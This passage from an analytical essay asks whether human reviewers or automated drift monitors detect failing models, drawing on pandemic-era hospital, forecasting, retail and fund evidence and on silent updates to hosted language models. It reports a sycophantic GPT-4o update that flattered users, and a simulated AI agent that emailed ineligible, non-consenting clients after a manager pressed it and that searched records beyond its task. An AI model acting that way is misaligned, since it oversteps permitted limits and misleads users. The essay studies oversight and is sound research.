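But Kagerbauer and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over different flagging thresholds. About one flagged patient in five died before the first wave, and about one in 14 died during it. A doctor checking flagged patients would have seen nearly four times as many false alarms for each correct one. The same models' performance can therefore look stable or much worse depending on the measure, and the more worrying measure is closer to what a reviewer would experience.

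Both pandemic figures are based on only 22 deaths. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.87 based on so few deaths has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.10, so the fall of 0.05 could be due to chance. The p-values in the paper are very small, but they come from comparing the scores of many models before and during the pandemic. All of those models were tested on the same 22 deaths, and adding models does not increase the number of patients.

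The inputs changed. For example, the share of obstetric patients rose from 19% to 25%, and the share of patients for whom staff had ordered blood before surgery rose from 31% to 38%. Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to make the models more robust by giving recent data more weight, training only on the last six months before 2020, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of this prevented the decline. They conclude that hospitals need to monitor models closely and review their predictions critically.

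Their data suggest that such a review would be hard to do from outcomes alone. About 1% of patients died after surgery both before and during the first wave. The whole hospital had 22 deaths in two months, so an individual surgeon would have had almost no evidence to judge from.

Some models also recovered within months. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that forecasts of the next day's electricity demand became less accurate in New York and Florida after the pandemic began. By May, accuracy had returned to normal in New York but not in Florida. A reviewer in New York would have had at most a couple of months to correct the additional errors, which makes it less likely that review would have been worthwhile.

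### People and models forecasting the epidemic

In these hospitals and power grids, nobody recorded what a person would have predicted without the model. In epidemic forecasting, people and models predicted the same numbers in the same weeks, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues had a small crowd of researchers and volunteers predict weekly cases and deaths between October 2020 and March 2021. They repeated the exercise over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021 for *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024).

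Forecasters gave a best guess and a range of likely values. The researchers scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for missing the actual number, so lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of an ensemble that combined the forecasts of several research groups. A value below 1 means the forecast was better than the ensemble.

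| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd, Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Unadjusted model, Germany and Poland | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Crowd, UK | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Crowd adjusting a model, UK | 1.20 | 2.10 |

In Germany and Poland, the crowd's score for cases was 11% better than the ensemble's. Research teams often adjust their models when the output looks implausible, so the ensemble already included some human judgement. Bosse and colleagues deliberately left one model's output unadjusted. This model assumed that the infection would keep spreading at its current rate, and it is closer to what an institution would have without a reviewer. The crowd's score was 36% better than this model's, although part of the gap arises because the crowd forecast averages several people's predictions and the model's is a single forecast.

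The crowd seems to have done best when conditions changed suddenly. In November 2020, German case numbers stopped rising and began to fall. Neither the crowd nor the models predicted the turn, and the unadjusted model continued to project exponential growth. The crowd adapted to the new trend fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues think the forecasters may have known that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its criteria for testing on 11 November. If so, this would be good evidence that people have information a model lacks, but the researchers didn't ask the forecasters why they changed their predictions, and most of them came from Britain.

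The crowd of human forecasters did worse than the ensemble at predicting deaths in Germany and Poland. Deaths follow cases after a delay, which a model can calculate more precisely than a person can estimate. Another simple model that predicted deaths from earlier cases scored 1.22, slightly better than the crowd. So human judgement helped more with numbers that depended on new government decisions than with numbers that followed from available data.

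The forecasters were also much too confident. Their ranges for cases should have contained the actual number 90% of the time, but did so only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The models' ranges for cases were also too narrow, but less so. A hospital that used the crowd's forecasts to decide how many beds to keep free could have run out, even though the crowd's best guesses were good.

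It would be unwise to generalise much from these results. In Germany and Poland, the median number of forecasters for any prediction was six, and the only two people who took part every week had also co-written the study. Participants could consult models, so this isn't a pure test of human judgement. By October 2020 they had lived with COVID-19 for more than half a year, so their forecasts are weak evidence of what they would have done in March. Bosse and colleagues mention earlier research in which people predicted American flu seasons better than models did, but did slightly worse with an outbreak of chikungunya, which was then largely new to the Americas. This fits the worry that reviewers' experience is least useful when a disease is new to them too.

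The British study had more participants, with a median of 17 per week, but its results depend on the scoring method. On the ordinary scale, the crowd predicted cases slightly worse than the ensemble did. When Bosse and colleagues scored the logarithms of the numbers, which gives less weight to errors at the peak, the crowd did slightly better, with a relative score of 0.96. The ensemble tended to predict fewer cases, which helped its score after the peak and hurt it while cases were rising. Which forecast is better therefore depends partly on whether an institution worries more about preparing for too many patients or too few.

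Some British forecasters also adjusted a model, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The model estimated how many people each infected person would infect. Forecasters could change that estimate for the coming weeks, and the model then calculated the resulting cases and deaths. The adjusted death forecasts scored about twice as badly as the ensemble's. Most people who used both methods also scored worse on deaths when they adjusted the model than when they predicted deaths directly.

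The design probably explains much of this. Forecasters could preview how their changes would affect cases but not deaths, and they could not change the model's assumption about what proportion of reported cases would end in death. Vaccination and a new variant were changing that proportion at the time, so forecasters were adjusting one part of the model while another part was out of date. For cases, where they could see the effect of their changes, adjusting the model worked about as well as predicting directly. The study doesn't report how well the unadjusted model would have done in Britain, so it can't show whether the adjustments made it better or worse.

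### Buyers and planners

*AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways the Chinese retailer Alibaba decided how much stock to order. Traditionally, software recommended an order and a human buyer could ignore it. Under a new system, the software's decision was final. Of the pandemic evidence, this comes closest to providing the missing control group, because the same company ordered goods with and without people who could override the software.

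The buyers did worse in the crisis. During lockdowns in Chinese cities they panicked and placed very large orders, which led to the bullwhip effect, where changes in demand cause bigger and bigger swings in orders further up the supply chain. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that the products people managed had larger orders and more sellouts. The larger orders didn't prevent shortages because large orders take longer to arrive during a major disruption, when every retailer wants more stock. The software learned how suppliers responded to large orders, so it might estimate, for example, that doubling an order would lengthen the delivery time by 30% and reduce the share of the order delivered by 20%.

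The buyers noticed that conditions had changed, but they overreacted, all in the same direction. The simple argument for review overlooks this danger. A reviewer's independent judgement is less useful when many reviewers respond to the same frightening news. Large orders also made the shortage worse for everyone, whereas overreaction in the German case forecasts did not change the number of infections.

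The comparison probably favours the software. Three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba, and the recommendations buyers used to receive may have come from weaker software. The new software also learned from suppliers' behaviour during the disruption, so it wasn't the kind of outdated model that defenders of review have in mind. The trial at Alibaba's online supermarket ran from August 2020 to November 2021. Chicago Booth reports that the software did best with slow-moving products such as toilet brushes, and that people were still needed to handle promotions and talk to suppliers, who sometimes shared inside information. The report gives no separate figures for the lockdowns.

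Evidence from more ordinary conditions suggests that panic wasn't the buyers' only problem. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which planners could adjust a computer's prediction of demand. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely than downward ones to make the forecast worse, which matches the direction of the error at Alibaba. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked.

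FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers at a car-parts retailer who could override a model's choice of which parts each shop should stock. They overrode 48% of its recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they probably should not have overridden the model, and in about 10% they were right to. In another 10% they kept a recommendation they could have improved. The model alone would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 53% after the managers' changes. The managers corrected about half of the model's errors but replaced nearly half of its good recommendations with bad ones.

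The study behind these figures still recommends human discretion when demand is volatile or a product is new, because managers' overrides improved decisions under volatile demand. That supports the argument for review in unusual conditions. However, the odds of an override were only 5.7% higher for parts with volatile demand, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 49%. Like the laboratory participants who received worsening advice, these managers helped more when the model was weak mainly because they already overrode it so often. Their interventions had been costing the company money for years, but might have become worthwhile if a pandemic had made demand volatile everywhere.

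### Fund managers

Investors make a similar argument for human review. Active funds, whose managers choose which shares to buy, often do worse after fees than passive funds that follow an index, but they are supposed to make up for it when markets crash. The pandemic was a good test because American share prices peaked on 19 February 2020, fell rapidly for about a month and then largely recovered by the end of April.

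Wealth Professional's *Analysis of performance and flows offers evidence against popular hypothesis* reports the results of Lubos Pastor and Blair Vorsatz of the University of Chicago. Between 20 February and 30 April, 74.2% of active American share funds did worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This probably overstates the managers' failure, since many funds invest in other kinds of companies. Compared with indexes tailored to each fund's style, 57.6% did worse, which is much closer to half but still gives no sign that the managers made up for their usual underperformance. CEPR's *Mutual fund performance and flows under COVID-19*, a column on the same findings, explicitly rejects the idea that active funds compensate for poor average returns by doing well in recessions.

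An index, though, is a simple rule for holding shares and makes no predictions that a pandemic could make outdated. A more informative test compares discretionary funds, where people make the trading decisions, with systematic funds, which follow a model. An analysis published by CAIA, an association for investment professionals, found that systematic hedge funds did especially poorly during the COVID-19 crisis compared with discretionary ones. One explanation it offers is that the managers adapted to a new kind of event, while the models had no pandemic in their data. Lonsec, an Australian research firm, reports that systematic share funds lost an average of 15.3% in the first quarter of 2020, and it similarly blames processes designed for normal markets. Without a matching figure for discretionary funds, that loss is weak evidence about human judgement.

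Defenders of review would predict this pattern, but it began before the pandemic. In CAIA's analysis, systematic funds had lagged since 2018. Preqin's *Discretionary CTAs are outperforming their systematic counterparts* found that, among funds that trade futures contracts, discretionary ones were ahead in 2020 and also over the previous three and five years. Part of the discretionary managers' lead in the crisis may therefore have had nothing to do with the pandemic. The funds' results also bear on fallback, since they show how people perform when they make the decisions themselves, but a discretionary manager doesn't have to notice that a trusted model has stopped working before taking over from it.

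## Language models that changed without notice

A hosted language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on its provider's computers. Users request it by a name like "gpt-4", and the provider can change the model, or the software around it, without changing the name. Unlike the pandemic, such a change can happen unannounced, so it tests whether people notice on their own.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine providers disclose about their models. All nine offer identifiers with a date or version number, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently stands for. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it tested for safety. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. Its changelog records at least one of these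 upgrades, but a user who didn't read it could have noticed the change only from the model's answers.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested its March and June versions on the same questions in eight kinds of task. Performance changed considerably, sometimes for the worse, and the June version failed to follow most of the simple formatting instructions in the test.

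In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from over 90% to about 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that the original test contained only primes, and GPT-4 had switched from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime". ABI Research's *GPT Problems Are Back in the News with Evidence of Model Drift* presents the 2% figure as a sign of models degrading, but a model that had forgotten what a prime number is and guessed would be right about half the time.

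Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the change in GPT-4's behaviour did not show that it had lost an ability. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou included numbers that weren't prime, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attribute part of the decline to the model following instructions less well. The evidence therefore shows that GPT-4 changed, but not that it became less intelligent. Even without a loss of ability, a change in the format of its answers can break software that relies on them.

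How quickly users noticed is harder to establish. Bajaj (2026) writes in *Evaluation Blindness* that a change in GPT-4 began in March 2023, that posts on developer forums revealed it about 168 hours later, and that no monitor raised an alert. The passage cites no source, and Bajaj labelled the incidents in the dataset. Since 168 hours is exactly seven days, the figure looks like "about a week" converted into hours. The date is also odd, because OpenAI only released GPT-4 that month.

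Nobody outside OpenAI could have timed the delay. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested. Gaikwad, who has drafted standard terms for reporting such incidents, names the interval before the first monitoring signal but does not define it as measurable. The 168 hours are not usable evidence of how fast users raise an alarm.

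### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and didn't announce it, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

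OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and a few of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not flag sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the staff's impressions.

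That is a good example of people catching what measurements missed, but it is only one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't reported how often testers felt uneasy about the others. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease about this one was not evidence of a problem.

Users' opinions had also helped to cause the fault. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the users in the trial then approved of the result. People who enjoy being agreed with are less likely to report that the model agrees too much. After the release, OpenAI relied on its own signals as well as user feedback, so complaints were not the only reason it responded quickly.

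### Two rounds of complaints about Claude

In the next case, users clearly noticed the problem before the developer did. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users began to complain about worse answers from its model Claude in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after they became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that it had identified the root causes by 12 September.

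Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests among servers.

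Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the tool did by default on 4 March, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users quickly reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic began investigating in early March, much sooner than the year before, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use. Two further changes made the tool worse before Anthropic had fixed all the problems.

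The table shows how long each fault lasted before the developer's first fix.

| Change | Introduced | First fix | Days | What users might notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 | Flattery |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output from Claude | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
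| Faulty selection of Claude's next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 | Worse answers, on and off |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | A tool that felt less intelligent |
| Claude Code repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to Claude Code to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

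The two faults that lasted longest only made answers somewhat worse, while strange characters and flattery disappeared within days. This fits the earlier point that a large or odd failure is easier to notice than a moderate rise in ordinary errors. But seven faults at two companies are weak evidence for a pattern, and Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the last fault.

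The delays also include the time developers needed to find a cause after accepting that something was wrong. A system-level alarm is less useful if nobody can tell what to switch off, and in March 2026 finding the cause seems to have taken most of the month.

Automated monitoring does much better with other kinds of failure. *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, analysed 156 serious incidents on a large platform that runs language models and found that software had detected 74% of them. Software can probably detect a server crash more easily than a poor answer because a crash produces an error message.

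For Claude Code, InfoQ (2026) lists more specific reasons why internal checks failed. Anthropic's staff used different versions of the tool from the public, the deletion fault appeared only in sessions resumed after being left idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 1,100 tasks, by the formula used earlier for a doubled error rate. A programmer who gives the tool 20 tasks a day would need about eight weeks. Users who complained within days had either seen a much larger decline or were guessing.

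### What a crowd can detect

Many users pooling their answers could have detected the misrouting fault much sooner than one user alone. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose that 5% of answers are bad on an ordinary day, and that every misrouted request produces a bad one. The share of bad answers then rises to about 5.8%, and detecting that increase takes about 5,300 answers. One person sending 50 requests a day would need three and a half months to collect that many, while a thousand such people pooling their answers would need less than three hours. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, and about 20 answers would have been enough to detect it.

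Besides seeing more answers, a crowd of users is more likely to include someone affected by a fault. Once the system had sent one of a user's requests to the wrong server, it was likely to send the follow-ups there too, so a few users saw a severe decline while most saw none. If a fault constantly affects 0.8% of users, a lone reviewer has less than a 1% chance of being among them, but a thousand users will include about eight who are, and each may become suspicious after only a handful of answers. Likewise, somebody in a large crowd will resume an idle session and find that the tool has lost earlier context, even if the developer's staff never do.

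These users also had experience with the system from before the fault, which the hotline screeners in Allegheny County lacked. They could repeat an old request and compare the answers, and they could see on public forums that others had the same problem.

A single heavy user can sometimes do the pooling alone. InfoQ describes an audit of Claude Code by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses, such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. Like a nurse who counts alerts, she could measure this without waiting to learn whether each piece of code worked. The symptoms she reported closely match those in Anthropic's account, though that account does not confirm all of her claims.

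### Why so many complaints are mistaken

None of the developers' accounts includes the number of mistaken complaints, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate. The accounts are also a biased sample, because developers don't publish postmortems when they find no fault behind the complaints. Anthropic wrote about the complaints of August 2025 because it found faults that explained them.

Chance alone must produce many such complaints. By the earlier calculation for a 5% error rate, 260 of every thousand users who check 20 answers will see at least twice the usual number of errors, even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them posted a complaint after an unlucky week, an unchanged model would receive 5,000 complaints.

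These people read each other's posts, so their complaints aren't independent. Someone who has just seen a claim that the model is getting worse will remember the next bad answer and may report it, so complaints can multiply after a single popular post. If people complained independently, the weekly total would typically vary by only about 70, and a rise of 500 would stand out clearly. People also give a model harder tasks as they get used to it, and then blame the model for the failures. A developer can't treat every surge as a sign of a fault, which helps explain why Anthropic waited until late August.

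Users can be right that a model has changed even if the change didn't cause most of the bad answers they complain about. In the example with 5.8% bad answers, about seven in eight of the bad answers would have occurred without the fault. If people complained about all bad answers equally often, about seven in eight complaints in early August had nothing to do with the misrouting. By the worst hour, that share would have fallen to about a quarter.

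Users can also notice a real decline but mistake its cause. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of high demand, so by its account, anyone who suspected this in 2025 was wrong about the cause of a real problem. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not to blame. Whether a user who wrote "the model has got worse" was mistaken is partly a matter of definition, but the answer hardly matters for deciding when to investigate.

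### Failures that give nobody a reason to complain

Complaints work only if somebody can see that an answer is bad. Facchini found a change that users probably could not have seen. In September 2025 and again a year later, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked 5,400 times how much to invest in the same imaginary startup, with only the founder's name, gender and university varied. The model's dated identifier and the wording of the requests were the same both times.

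In 2025, the model offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names. A year later this advantage was gone, and the advantage of having attended an elite university had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37. Together, the changes were statistically significant (p = 0.005), but none was significant alone under the strictest test. A third round five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the second. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed something around it. An investor who used the model would see one plausible recommendation for each startup, and a founder would never learn what the model would have offered someone with a different name.

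In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) describes a failure that occurred without any change to the model and that review of individual outputs would miss. He simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm where an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a contact database and email, had to send clients their quarterly results. Only 14 of the 415 people in the records were eligible, meaning that they were current clients, counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A manager then sent six messages pressing the agent to reach more people, without giving it permission to relax these conditions.

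When the agent's instructions left the conditions out, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In the largest run it wrote to 220 people, at least 206 of them ineligible, including 131 with no demonstrable consent. When the instructions stated the conditions, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. (The paper's abstract gives two, which appears to be the result with three messages from the manager instead of six.)

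Every email gave the correct return and benchmark comparison and ended with an appropriate closing. A compliance officer who approved the emails one by one would have found nothing to correct, so d in the break-even formula would have been zero however careful the officer was. Voroshilov notes that Hong Kong's financial regulator requires human review of a language model's output for high-risk uses, and he argues that such review can't detect this kind of harm.

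That is true of an officer who reads only the text. An officer who looked up a few recipients in the firm's records could have found the breach, just as a judge can find a wrong arrest count in a defendant's file. The agent's database searches would have revealed the breach sooner, because the agent searched more widely than the task allowed in all 15 runs without stated conditions. Nobody played the compliance officer in the simulation, so we don't know how often a real one would check the records or the searches. Voroshilov also scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

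The recipients had the missing information, since each might remember never agreeing to marketing. But they could complain only after the firm had sent the emails, and direct marketing without consent carries up to three years in prison under Hong Kong law.

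## Automated drift monitors compared with human reviewers

Each of the Hong Kong agent's emails looked fine on its own, but a program that counted the recipients would have found far too many. A drift monitor does this kind of counting. It compares many recent cases with earlier ones and alerts somebody if they differ too much. If such software reliably alerts people to system-level problems, the most promising argument for keeping a human reviewer is much weaker.

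### Three things a monitor can test

A monitor can test a model's inputs, its outputs or, once outcome labels arrive, its errors.

The simplest input test compares one variable at a time. In the imaginary hospital, a monitor could detect the Fahrenheit thermometers immediately by comparing this week's average temperature reading with the average in the training records. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a monitor for a model with 91 inputs will raise four or five false alarms per run on average. Separate tests can also miss small changes that matter. When Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to American court data, a test on age alone did not detect the change, although the model's false positives had increased.

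Many monitors therefore use a two-sample test, which compares all the variables together. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy, works like this:

1. The program draws a sample of old records and a sample of new ones.
2. It computes a similarity for every pair of records, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different.
3. It adds the average similarity between two old records to the average between two new ones, then subtracts twice the average between an old and a new one. If nothing has changed, the result is close to zero.
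4. It shuffles all the records into two random groups and repeats the calculation many times, to find out how large the result gets by chance.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used 200 records of each kind and 999 shuffles. If five shuffles give a result at least as large as the one from the unshuffled records, the p-value is (1 + 5)/(1 + 999) = 0.006.

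Output tests need only the model's predictions. A hospital can track the share of patients with an alert, or run the two-sample test on the predicted probabilities. It can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, since a model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. Zafar and colleagues point out that this estimate is reliable only if the model's probabilities match real frequencies and the sample is large. With the Fahrenheit thermometers, the hospital would estimate that the model is almost perfect, but it would notice the fault within a day if it counted alerts.

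### Adding up errors over time

Once outcomes are known, a monitor can count errors directly. The usual method comes from factory quality control and keeps a running total called a cumulative sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here x(t) is the number of errors in week t. The allowance k is set between the normal and the worrying error count, so the total tends to fall in normal weeks and rise in bad ones. The total never drops below zero, so a year of low error counts can't offset a bad month that follows.

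Suppose the hospital learns 100 outcomes a week, and its model is normally wrong in 5% of cases. The hospital wants to detect a doubling of this error rate, so it sets k = 7.5, halfway between 5 and 10 errors a week, and h = 5. The error rate doubles at the start of week 6.

| Week | Errors, x(t) | x(t) − k | S(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
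| 4 | 3 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 10 | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 9 | +1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, because a normal week has 8 or more errors about 13% of the time. With these settings, the rule takes 2.9 weeks on average to detect a doubled error rate and gives a false alarm about once every seven years. An alarm triggered by any single week with 12 or more errors is slower and less reliable, with an average delay of 3.4 weeks and a false alarm every four and a half years.

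The advantage is larger for small, lasting changes. In data on escalator breakdowns, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that a cumulative sum reached the alarm level by the 16th observation, while a chart that tested each observation separately never reached it. But the choice of measure can matter more than accumulation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares ways to detect when a language model starts making things up, all at the same false-alarm rate. Accumulating evidence shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (words or parts of words), and using a better measure of each token shortened it by 12.9.

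Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. In the example, raising h from 5 to 8 would add just over a week to the delay and make false alarms about a tenth as common. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models for fairness, reports a less favourable trade-off in 48 simulated runs, each with a shift halfway through.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Median delay | Average time between false alarms |
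| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 periods | 10 periods |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 period | 21 periods |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 periods | 52 periods |

Even the most sensitive setting missed seven shifts. But an institution can measure these rates in advance and choose between them, which it can't do with human reviewers.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested a monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor ran a two-sample test on the model's outputs, so it did not need to wait to learn which patients had died.

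The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The shift was harmful, since the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to the more sensitive troponin test, the change that Finlayson and colleagues use as an example. That result may have been correct, because troponin was one of 91 inputs and may have had little effect on the predictions.

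When the researchers compared all the pandemic patients with earlier ones, the monitor detected no shift. It detected one only when they used 14-day windows, and only in April 2020. The nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts that same month, so on this evidence the software would not have been much faster than people.

Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model on recent data after each alarm. They report that this worked better than leaving the model alone or retraining it at fixed intervals, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. They give a gain in AUROC of 0.44 during the pandemic, which would mean the old model scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the paper lists, so 0.44 may be a misprint. The study was also a simulation on old records, and the researchers searched for the alarm threshold and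 window lengths that worked best, which a hospital can't do before the shift happens.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) asked whether a hospital can detect drift by tracking a model's performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto and a model that screens for 14 conditions. COVID-19 changed the X-rays by introducing an unusual pattern of lung damage and by keeping other patients away.

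The model's average AUROC stayed about the same through the first wave, but a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay. Kore and colleagues write that both changes were "obvious to human radiologists", but they did not measure when the radiologists noticed.

The test needed a lot of data. When the researchers added extra male patients to the sample, the test detected no change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it detected only an increase of 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect that many X-rays. Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase to detect a change in those over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference.

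Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. But hospitals worry about drift mainly because it might harm patients, and the model's measured performance had not got worse, so an alarm about its drift is arguably a false alarm.

However, a stable average can hide harm. In the experiments with artificial shifts, average scores changed by less than 3%, while those for individual conditions changed more. The sample of labelled cases can also go out of date, a problem Kore and colleagues illustrate with a hospital that checks a fixed mix of patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month. It measures an error rate of about 9%. If women later make up 90% of its patients, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still gives about 9%. An input test would detect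 the change in patients immediately.

### Ageing sepsis models in Boston

In 2022, the medical news site STAT and researchers at MIT investigated how the performance of hospital models changes over time. MIT News quotes STAT's finding that small shifts in data can make the accuracy of popular algorithms "plummet". The investigation's technical report, *AI Gone Astray* by Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), supports a narrower claim.

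Epic and Dascena keep their commercial models private, so Yang and colleagues built replicas that use the same kinds of data. They trained the replicas on data from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients without retraining. The table gives the AUROC of the neural-network versions.

| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
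| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic's | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's (vital signs and age) | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The first model ended up barely better than guessing, mostly because the hospital switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015 and the model had learned only the old ones. The other two models declined much less, and a simpler statistical model with all of Epic's inputs fell from 0.706 to 0.626.

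A monitor on the inputs would have caught this failure almost at once, because the old codes stopped appearing. Doctors at the hospital presumably knew about the new codes, but they could have raised an alarm only if they also knew that the score relied on the old ones.

The rest of the decline is harder to interpret because the outcome labels had also changed. The researchers dated the start of sepsis partly by when doctors ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. In later years staff took fewer samples early in a patient's stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. A monitor that counts errors would flag the model as failing, even if the patients' illness had not changed.

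Other models may decline too slowly for anyone on a ward to notice. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) used the same hospital's data in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* and found that their sepsis model's AUROC fell by at most 0.09. Among 100 patients, 11 with sepsis, the old model missed one more case than it used to. Training methods meant to make models resistant to such shifts did not help.

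*Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, by Halamka and Cerrato, reports that Nigam Shah of Stanford would like vendors to state how fast a model's performance declines and how often to retrain it, for example every eight months. Scheduled retraining doesn't depend on a monitor or a doctor noticing a problem. It would suit gradual decline, but after a sudden change like the new codes, the model could stay broken for up to eight months.

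### Alarms about harmless changes

Badea and colleagues tested whether drift alarms indicate harm. They altered two public chest X-ray models' internal descriptions of each image in a way that the final layer ignores, so every prediction stayed the same. A test on the internal descriptions raised an alarm in all six versions of this experiment, while a test on the outputs raised none. When they changed the images themselves, for instance with blur or noise, the test on internal descriptions raised an alarm 97% of the time and the test on outputs 52%.

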